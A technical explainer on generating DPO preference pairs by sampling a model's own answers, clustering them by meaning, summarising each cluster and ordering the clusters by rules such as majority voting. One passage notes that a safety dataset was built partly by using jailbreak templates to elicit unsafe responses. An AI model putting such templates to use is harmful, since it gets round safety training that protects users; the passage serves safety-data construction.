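# Generating preference data by having a language model summarise its own sampled responses

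## What the method does and what it replaces

After a language model has learned to continue text and imitate example answers, developers usually train it further on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). People have mostly done this marking, but the model being trained (the policy) can also produce preference pairs from its own output. It answers the same prompt several times, with each answer (a sample) drawn at random. A sorting step groups the samples by meaning, and the policy condenses each group into one text in a step called self-summarisation. One of these texts then serves as the chosen response and another as the rejected one.

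The main reason to use this method is that human labels take a long time to collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers to a demanding question about a document. Simply choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average, so ten thousand such pairs would take more than 1,100 hours. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

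Easier material takes less time to label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large data-collection project, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its annotators, who numbered fewer than 20, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human label with $0.001 to $0.01 per label from a language model. Expert work is even scarcer. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts, and an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91% of the pairs. Large companies can afford full-time annotation teams, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, but labels for one domain do not carry over well to another. Even with enough money, preference labels are hard to verify. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a label often has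 no true value to check it against, since two careful annotators may legitimately differ.

### The loss that the pairs feed

The usual way to train on pairs was to fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer, and then to run reinforcement learning against its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate network. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy for that goal has a known form,

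$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)]$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in that difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

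$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the policy finds the response more probable than the reference model does, and $m$ is the margin between the two responses of a pair.
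- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.
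- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so for any pair of responses both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen response to +2 (about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference) and lowers that of the rejected response to −3 (about a twentieth as probable), the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

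The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is scaled by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the worked case, so a pair contributes less to the update once the policy ranks the two responses as labelled. The formula has no term for whether the labels are correct. Swapping them in the worked case gives the same policy a margin of −0.5, a loss of 0.974 and a weight of about 0.62.

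### The procedure in five steps

Suppose the prompt is a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator.

1. Sample. The policy answers the prompt ten times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. Sort by meaning. Six answers give three to four days, three give a week, and one asks how quickly the rice was cooled. These groups are the semantic categories.
3. Order the categories. Some rule, the ordering rule, decides which category supplies the chosen response and which the rejected one. Here it might put the largest category first and the second largest last.
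4. Summarise each. The policy, or a frozen copy of it, reads the six answers and writes one answer from them, then does the same with the three. The two resulting texts are the summary targets.
5. Train on the pair. The prompt and the two summary targets go into the DPO loss as $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$.

No published experiment appears to run all five steps together, so the evidence for the whole procedure is indirect and comes from papers that cover parts of it. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) covers sampling and sorting. It groups responses by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), ranks the groups by size, and takes the most frequent response in each group as the representative. It involves no summarising or training. Two other papers use methods similar to the summarising step. In *Making, not Taking,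 the Best of N*, Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025) have a model fuse several responses into a new one, which they use as a final answer or as an example for another model to imitate. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) have a frozen copy of the initial policy merge the current policy's samples, and they use the merged text as a reference for scoring those samples in reinforcement learning. Neither paper turns merged texts into chosen and rejected responses.

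### Selecting a response and writing one

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes the common recipe for building preference pairs without human labels. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the chosen and rejected ones. The recipe involves no sorting step and no new text beyond these samples. Five samples per prompt already bring significant gains, but drawing more under the same rule does not improve the trained model. Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, repeats the recipe at every training step with fresh samples.

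This is selection: an existing sample becomes the target unchanged. Khairi and colleagues write the difference in two lines. With a pool of candidates $Y$ and a scoring function $S$, selection returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y, x),$$

while their fusing model $F$ returns $y^* = F(x, Y)$, a text from outside the pool. (They also allow $F$ to copy one candidate whole if it beats the others throughout, so "outside the pool" describes the usual case.)

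Selecting one of the samples can't produce anything better than the best sample, but a model that writes a new response can combine a correct step from one sample with a correct conclusion from another. There is some evidence that models do this. Khairi and colleagues had Command A translate each passage five times and then fuse the five translations into one. They compared the result with the best of the five, chosen using a human reference translation that a real selector would not have. The fused translation was better in German, Russian and Chinese, but not in the other seven languages. Jayalath and colleagues report that the merged answer differs from the majority of samples on 5–15% of questions and can be right even when it disagrees with every sample.

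It is unclear how far this carries over to the five-step procedure. Both groups merged everything the model had produced, including conflicting answers, and Jayalath and colleagues credit much of the benefit to the model having to examine those conflicts. Sorting by meaning removes most of the conflicts before the summariser reads anything. When all six answers say three to four days, the summariser can only combine their reasons, caveats and wording. Both experiments also aimed only for the best text, whereas a preference pair needs a worse text too, and a summariser that quietly corrects mistakes makes that harder to produce.

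CH-Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether preference pairs work better with responses written for the purpose than with responses selected from samples. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own responses based on passages that annotators had marked, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head comparisons) of 1612, against 1465 for a model trained on the same number of pairs of ordinary ranked samples. The difference may not be due to the pairs alone, since the first model was also trained to imitate the rewrites and used a different loss. The study also tested revising one response with human guidance, whereas the method in this report condenses a whole category of responses without it.

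### On-policy and off-policy texts

One clear advantage of selection is that the policy actually produced the text in answer to the prompt. Text that the policy generates during training is on-policy, while text from people, another model or a fixed older dataset is off-policy. Because the policy changes during training, it may end up writing nothing like the responses in an old dataset, and the loss is then computed on comparisons between texts that the policy no longer produces.

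*CroCo* (2026) measured the effect by running a second model's responses through an otherwise unchanged DPO pipeline. EuroLLM-9B did better with its own responses in 10 of 14 settings. When trained on responses from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points over its starting level, and often nothing.

However, the advantage is not general. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on each type of data, labelled the pairs with the same preference model in both cases, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

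| Starting model | Before training | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After one round of training on off-policy pairs, Zephyr gained more from on-policy pairs (up to 33.3%) than from a second off-policy round (23.8%). Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied pairs early in alignment and high-quality pairs later. If they are right, a weak policy is a poor candidate for any method that trains it only on its own output, summarised or not.

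Summary targets fall between the two sorts. The policy writes them, but while reading several samples and following an instruction to condense them. Given only the prompt, it might almost never write the same thing. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) offers a usable test, counting a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$. It argues that for a chosen response far below that threshold, the log-ratio grows without bound and the gradient vanishes. That seems too strong, because a language model gives every string some positive probability, and at the start of training the log-ratio is 0 for any text, however unlikely. But it is reasonable to worry about training on very unlikely responses, and CH-Wang and colleagues say only that they hope fine-tuning can reach their rewrites because the same model wrote them.

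According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the DPO loss gives no explicit signal to raise the probability of high-reward responses that are missing from the pairs. A summary used as the training target is therefore most useful when it is better than the samples, though it is easiest to learn from when it still resembles them.

### Writing the texts and deciding between them

"Self-generated" can refer to writing the responses or to judging which is better. In the standard DPO outline, the model writes the responses and people judge them. Rafailov and colleagues automated the judging in one of their own experiments, where a model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and a sentiment classifier ranked them. In the select-the-extremes recipe, the judge is a reward model, which has usually been trained on human labels.

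In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write responses and to judge them. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt, scored each response out of five three times, and averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless their scores were tied. The method still relied on human rankings, because the model had learned to judge from 1,630 examples that its developers kept for having scores that agreed with those rankings.

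Self-summarisation only writes the responses, so a separate ordering rule has to decide which is preferred. That rule may count samples, consult the model's own judgement or use an outside check. In the rice example, the model will condense the three answers that give a week as fluently as the six that give three to four days, and condensing them does not show which is correct. People still had an edge over language models in deciding between responses in the re-labelling test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Language models working alone matched the project's original human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without language models matched them on 81% and 76%.

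## Sampling responses and sorting them by meaning

Suppose the policy answers the question "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win, and when?" ten times. Six answers give physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, which is correct. Three give physics for both prizes, and one is a refusal. No two answers have the same wording, but they fall into only three semantic categories, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

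The later steps depend on this spread. The rejected response comes from a second category, which wouldn't exist if all ten answers were correct. There would also be nothing to summarise if all ten answers were different.

### How many samples, and how varied

Research on semantic categories usually uses ten samples per question, for reasons largely unrelated to preference pairs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sort samples by meaning to measure a model's uncertainty about its answer. They tried up to 20 samples per question on three models and found no significant gain beyond 10. The computation required also keeps the number low. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that sampling 5 to 10 answers takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as sampling one.

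Building pairs takes more samples, because a category has to appear at least twice before there is anything to condense. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, $n$ independent samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$ and contain it exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. For answers that the policy gives 30% and 10% of the time, these probabilities are as follows.

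| Samples | 30% answer never appears | 30% answer appears twice or more | 10% answer never appears | 10% answer appears twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 47% | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 3% | 85% | 35% | 26% |
| 32 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 3% | 84% |

Ten samples are therefore enough to catch a common mistake but not a rare one. Many prompts also have more possible answers than the Curie question. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that if category frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, ten samples will probably miss at least one category when there are more than four.

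The variety of the samples depends mainly on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Raising it makes the answers more diverse but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, on two question-answering datasets of quite different difficulty. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the context, and the sorting step's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing were right only 61% of the time, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

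Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely words at each step, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. A temperature between 0.5 and 1 is therefore a sensible starting point. However, all of these experiments used settings chosen to predict wrong answers, and none involved training a model on the resulting categories.

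Samples that are too similar are probably the more common problem. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question on CoQA, a dataset where the model reads a passage first. When the model got a question right, its ten answers had 1.27 distinct meanings on average. Since each question has at least one, at least 73% of those questions had exactly one and would yield no pair. On TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, the average was 1.89 for questions it got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Most pairs will therefore probably come from prompts that are hard for the policy.

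### Categories named in advance

Developers can choose some categories before sampling. For example, a developer who wants the policy to refuse dangerous requests can define two categories, such as safe and unsafe or answer and refusal, and have a classifier or the policy itself assign each response to one. This takes one check per sample, and the categories mean the same thing for every prompt.

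The crudest classifier is a list of phrases. Farquhar and colleagues used one because GPT-4 often declined to answer their questions about little-known people. If more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they treated the model as maximally uncertain. Such a list is quick to apply but easily misclassifies answers. This one would miss the refusal "I can't confirm the dates" and would count a good medical answer as a refusal if it mentioned a disease of unknown cause.

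A bigger difficulty is that a named category can hold responses with little in common. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) base a training method on the assumption that good responses to a prompt resemble one another and bad ones do not. One of their examples is an arithmetic problem with one correct total and any number of wrong ones. If they are right, a category called "wrong" is poorly suited to summarising. A summariser given both "physics both times" and "chemistry both times" would have to pick one error or blend the two into an answer the policy never gave.

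Named categories work well for properties such as refusal, where responses in the same category resemble one another. They can also serve as a first pass. In the Curie case, a classifier could set aside the one refusal, and a finer method could then sort the nine answers.

### Categories that come from the samples

For most questions nobody can list the possible answers beforehand, so the categories have to come from the samples themselves. The standard way is to test for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts that entail each other mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues turn this into a simple algorithm:

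1. Put the first sample in a category of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of an existing category. Attach the question to both texts, since "1903 and 1911" means nothing without it.
3. Ask an entailment model whether the old text entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the old.
4. If both answers are yes, add the sample to that category. Otherwise try the next category.
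5. If the sample matches no category, start a new one with it. Return to step 2 until no samples remain.

Ten samples make 45 possible pairs, but the algorithm rarely compares them all, because it checks each sample against only one member of each category. If the six correct Curie answers come first, then the three wrong ones, then the refusal, it needs 12 comparisons, or 24 entailment checks. The entailment model can be small. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and checked 300 of its decisions by hand on each dataset. It was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5, asking it directly whether one possible answer entails the other.

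The sizes of the categories then give the semantic entropy, a measure of how divided the policy is over the meaning of its answer:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, $n_k$ the number of samples in category $k$, $n$ the total number of samples, and $\log$ the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the nat. The Curie answers give

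$$0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.898 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give $\log 10 \approx 2.303$. This discrete version of the measure needs only counts. If the model's probabilities are available, $p_k$ can instead be the total probability of the responses in category $k$, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

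Entropy estimated from ten samples tends to be too low because it leaves out categories that have not appeared yet. The classic Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next sample falls in a new category as the number of one-member categories divided by $n$. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) takes this estimate as its starting point. For the Curie answers it is 1/10, which is only a rough figure. If the true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected chance after ten samples would be $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{10} = 0.043$.

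An older correction scales each share by 0.9 to allow for unseen categories, then gives extra weight to categories that ten samples could easily have missed. This raises the Curie entropy to about 1.06. McCabe and colleagues tested a refined version on five models, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83.

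For choosing prompts, the entropy is less useful than the counts behind it. If seven answers agreed and the other three were all different, the entropy would be 0.940, hardly more than in the Curie case, but there would be no second category worth summarising. Entropy also has a mixed record at detecting errors. Farquhar and colleagues report that across 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. But Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found that the method rated correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with five samples per question. That benchmark is small, with only 600 responses, but a developer trying to save money might use just such a small policy and few samples. In any case, the ordering rule determines whether the largest category is also ranked best.

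### Where entailment draws the line

The entailment test can be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers to a question about when a television service launched gave the full date and others only the year. The algorithm put them in separate categories, although the difference hardly mattered. In the Curie case, an answer that added "shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" would entail the plain correct answer but not be entailed by it, so the more informative answer could end up in a category of its own.

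Kuhn and colleagues also used a looser rule for short answers, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule can make the opposite mistake and group answers that differ in meaning. If the first sample reads only "physics in 1903", both the correct answer and "physics in 1903 and physics in 1911" entail it. Unless the entailment model detects a contradiction, both join the first sample's category, and the summariser receives a right and a wrong answer together. If the correct answer had come first, the wrong one would not have matched it. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that even under the strict rule, their categories can depend on the order of the comparisons because the entailment model makes mistakes, though they rarely saw this cause trouble. A precaution that takes little compute is to sort the answers again in a different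 order and discard prompts whose categories change.

Some newer measures calculate uncertainty from degrees of similarity between responses, without assigning each response to a group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) reviews several of these measures and notes that they remain sensitive to the choice of similarity function. Self-summarisation still requires assigning responses to groups, since the summariser needs a definite list of responses to condense.

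### Sorting by distance between embeddings

Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together, and comparing embeddings takes much less compute than running entailment checks on many long responses. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to thin out a pool of 65 responses to each prompt. It grouped them with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It then kept one response from each of five groups, usually the one nearest the centre, which reduced the number of pairs to label from 2,080 to 10 per prompt. But the responses came from 65 different models, so they would have varied far more than repeated samples from one policy. K-means also returns as many groups as the user asks for. If all ten Curie answers were correct and the user asked for five groups, it would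 still split them, by wording or length.

Liu and colleagues come closer to building preference pairs this way. Their method, Self-Contrast, starts from prompts that already have a good reference answer, which serves as the chosen response. The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, or 64 when the method needs many rejected ones. An embedding model measures how similar each response is to the reference, which in effect sorts the responses into two categories, near and far. Only the least similar 25% (75% on a harmlessness dataset) can become rejected responses.

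They trained Mistral-7B on 18,000 prompts and scored it on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of ten. With one rejected response per prompt, the model scored 7.28, compared with 7.06 when the rejected response was a random sample and 7.22 for DPO on the dataset's own preference labels. Using sixteen rejected responses per prompt raised the score to 7.41. These results support using distance from a trusted answer to identify bad responses. The five-step procedure has no trusted answer, and Liu and colleagues did not summarise any responses.

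They also found that the filter can be too strict. As they restricted the pool to more distant responses, more of the responses scored worse than the reference under a reward model, but the trained model eventually got worse. Very distant responses are often off topic or so obviously bad that the policy learns little from rejecting them. The same presumably holds for rejected responses sampled at a very high temperature.

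Grouping answers to factual questions by embedding carries a further risk that neither Liu and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues measured. An embedding reflects a text's topic, tone and length as well as its claims. The correct answer "physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911" differs by one word from the wrong answer "physics in 1903 and physics in 1911", and its embedding may well be closer to that of the wrong answer than to that of a correct answer in three chatty paragraphs. The groups could then separate short answers from long ones, and training would teach the policy to prefer a style. An entailment check on a few pairs from each group is therefore worth running before relying on the groups.

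### Long answers

Entailment works best on answers that make one claim. Two biographies of Marie Curie might agree on both her Nobel Prizes, but one gives the wrong birthplace and the other leaves it out. They don't entail each other, so a strict test puts every biography in its own category.

Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 separate claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This let them compute semantic entropy over short answers and average it across each claim's questions. Poorly targeted questions were the main source of error. At about seven claims per biography, the method needs nearly 130 extra answers for one text, which is a lot of sampling for a single training prompt.

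Sorting on one part of the response takes much less compute. For the Curie question, that part is the list of prizes and years, which a model can extract from each response before the entailment test. Responses in the same category will then agree on the prizes but may still contain errors elsewhere, which pass to the step that merges their claims. This seems acceptable when a prompt has one central answer. A request for a whole biography has none, so it is probably better to leave such prompts out.

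### Prompts with one category, or categories of one

Research on semantic entropy can assign a unanimous set of answers an entropy of 0, but a procedure that builds preference pairs has to handle such a set differently. The obvious first step is to draw more samples, because ten identical answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. A policy that gives a different answer 26% of the time will still produce ten identical answers about one time in twenty. With 32 samples, the same is true of a policy that gives a different answer 9% of the time. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help here, because it is zero whenever no category has exactly one member, however few samples there are.

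If more samples at a moderate temperature still agree, it is better to drop the prompt than to raise the temperature until the responses differ. To save sampling, a developer could predict which prompts will lead the policy to give responses with different meanings. Kossen and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to tell high from low semantic entropy using the model's internal state. One version uses the state before the model has written any of the answer. They built these classifiers to detect hallucinations with less computation, so their use for choosing training prompts is untested.

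A category with only one member, such as the refusal in the Curie example, gives the summariser nothing to combine, and using that response unchanged would be selecting a sample rather than summarising. The simplest course is to set the refusal aside and build the pair from the six correct answers and the three wrong ones. Before discarding a lone response, though, it makes sense to compare it with several members of each larger category, not only the first, in case one wrong entailment judgement separated it. If every sample ends up in its own category, the test may be too fine for the question, and sorting by the central answer may group some of them. If it doesn't, that prompt has to be discarded too.

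Dropping prompts can leave consistent errors uncorrected. Farquhar and colleagues stress that semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. A policy that answered "physics both times" in all ten samples would look completely certain, and the procedure would discard the prompt without producing a pair that could correct the answer.

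## Deciding which category is preferred

After sampling and sorting, the Curie question has one category of six answers, one of three and a single refusal. The ordering rule decides which category is preferred. It is the only source of information about which response the policy should prefer, because neither summarising nor the DPO loss tests which answer is correct.

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which response is preferred. They trained models on preference pairs built from the models' own translations and summaries, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The swapped pairs consistently gave worse results, and in nearly all cases they left the model worse than it had been before training.

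A rule that is sometimes wrong can still be useful. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so a wrong pair roughly cancels a right one if the two are otherwise similar. A rule that is right on 75 pairs out of 100 therefore has about the same initial effect as 50 correct pairs, and a rule that is right on 50 has none.

### Setting the order in a written policy

Developers who name their categories in advance can often rank them in advance too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, has two such rules for its safety data. On a harmful prompt, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. On a harmless prompt, the chosen response is a safe answer and the rejected one is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a request the model should have answered.

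A refusal can therefore be the chosen or the rejected response, depending on the prompt. If a classifier mistakes a question about killing a process on a Linux computer for a harmful one, the refusal becomes the chosen response, and the pair trains the model to refuse a question the developer wanted it to answer.

NVIDIA's team took its responses from five open-source models. It got the unsafe ones by using jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training), or by asking directly and finding harmful output with a classifier. It used other templates to produce the over-refusals. The team then filtered the responses and picked one pair per prompt at random. It trained a reward model on these pairs and other preference data, so the pairs illustrate the rule but don't show how a policy would change if it were trained on them with DPO.

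Another experiment in *Nemotron 3 Nano* did apply DPO to a model's own samples, to stop the model from calling tools, such as a Python interpreter, when none were available. The model answered 2,000 maths and science questions 32 times each. Under fixed rules, correct answers ranked above incorrect ones, and any call to an unavailable tool counted against an answer. After 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. Only the correctness rule requires an answer key, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two rules.

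The category that the policy ranks first also matters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse with models trained to give a safe and helpful response wherever possible. In controlled experiments, the second approach was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. A rule that ranked refusals first on every doubtful prompt would lose this benefit. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an explicit response policy framework as its main advance over the earlier model's safety data.

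A written policy works well when it names an important property that a classifier can recognise. But it can't rank the two Curie answers, since both are safe, polite and on topic.

### Labels based on the instruction

A developer could use the templates as a shortcut, asking the policy for a good response with one instruction and a worse response with another, then labelling each response by the instruction that produced it. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked in *CantoneseLLM v2* whether such labels match the quality of the responses.

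Two versions of a Cantonese reasoning model answered 60,850 prompts four times each, twice with the plain system prompt and twice with an added instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive. The detailed responses were labelled positive and the plain ones negative from the outset, on the assumption that the added instruction would produce better responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain response won on 54.2% of prompts, the detailed one won on 19.9%, and 25.9% were ties. Where there was a winner, preferring the detailed response would have been wrong 73% of the time. The larger model's plain responses also scored higher on average than its detailed ones, 3.78 out of five against 3.53.

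A label of this kind records which instruction the model received, and the model may not respond to that instruction as the developer expects. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that the label doesn't measure quality. However, the judge was a language model, and the smaller model had the unusual defect of leaving out its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. The verbose instruction seems to have made this worse, since the judge rated the completeness of the reasoning at 1.71 for verbose responses and 3.02 for plain ones. The result therefore doesn't show that asking for detail usually makes responses worse, but it does show that developers should have some of the responses scored before relying on the instruction as a label.

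The scoring rule that replaced the labels caused a different problem. It combined the judge's ratings with the language of the reasoning and the length of the text, and it required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. On a benchmark that told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, the share of replies that began with a bare letter fell from 70% before DPO to 10% afterwards. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to rewarding length but not compliance with instructions.

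### Counting the samples

The simplest rule that uses only the samples is to prefer the most common answer. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, call their version ScPO. The policy writes $k$ responses to a problem, and each response receives one vote for every response with the same final answer, itself included:

$$V(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_m) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\big].$$

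Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The response with the most votes becomes the chosen response $y_w$ and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected response $y_l$. ScPO drops the problem if $V(y_w)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. It also gives each remaining pair a weight,

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k},$$

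which multiplies the DPO loss and an added term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response. A pair with a narrow majority therefore has less influence.

In the Curie example, the correct answer has six votes, the false answer three and the refusal one. ScPO would choose a correct answer and reject the refusal, with a weight of $(6-1)/10 = 0.5$. That pair teaches the policy to answer rather than refuse but does not directly discourage the false answer. If the refusal is excluded, the false answer becomes the rejected response and the weight is $(6-3)/10 = 0.3$.

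Prasad and colleagues tested ScPO with 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). They sampled 8 responses per maths problem and 16 per puzzle. They compared ScPO with building preference pairs using a reward model, building pairs from known answers, and training the policy to imitate the majority answer without any rejected response. The scores below are after two rounds of training, except the reward-model score on ZebraLogic, which is after one.

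| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Pairs from a reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| Imitating the majority answer | 56.7% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| ScPO | 63.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Pairs from known answers | 64.3% | 20.3% | not tested |

ScPO performed nearly as well as training with known answers. In the first round on GSM8K, when neither method used extra problems, ScPO scored 61.0% and training with known answers scored 61.4%. Without weighting the pairs, ScPO scored 58.5% in that round. The second round is a less fair comparison because ScPO was by then also using new problems that a model had written, and the known-answer method was not.

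Votes worked well here because answers with more votes were more likely to be correct. Prasad and colleagues measured this association with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when more votes always go with the correct answer. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. Votes were more informative with more samples, and on GSM8K Somers' D rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.89 with sixteen.

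A higher vote threshold gives better pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, requiring 10% of the votes left 6,700 pairs, in which chosen responses were correct 18 percentage points more often than rejected ones. Requiring 50% widened that gap to 57 points but left 1,800 pairs, and requiring 70% widened it to 68 points but left only about 700. Training on the pairs from the 50% threshold produced the most accurate model, at 17.4%, compared with 15.4% for the loosest threshold and 14.8% for the strictest.

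These experiments are a close test of the ordering rule, but ScPO uses a random response from each group of matching answers, whereas the five-step procedure would use a summary. Maths problems also have a final answer that a program can extract and compare, which avoids most of the difficulties of sorting responses by meaning.

### When the most common answer is false

If the counts in the Curie example were reversed, with six samples giving physics for both prizes and three giving the correct answer, the false answer would become the chosen response and the correct answer the rejected one. The majority would still pass a half-vote threshold, and the weight would still be 0.3. Training would push the policy as strongly as before, but toward the false answer. The counts alone don't show whether the majority answer is correct.

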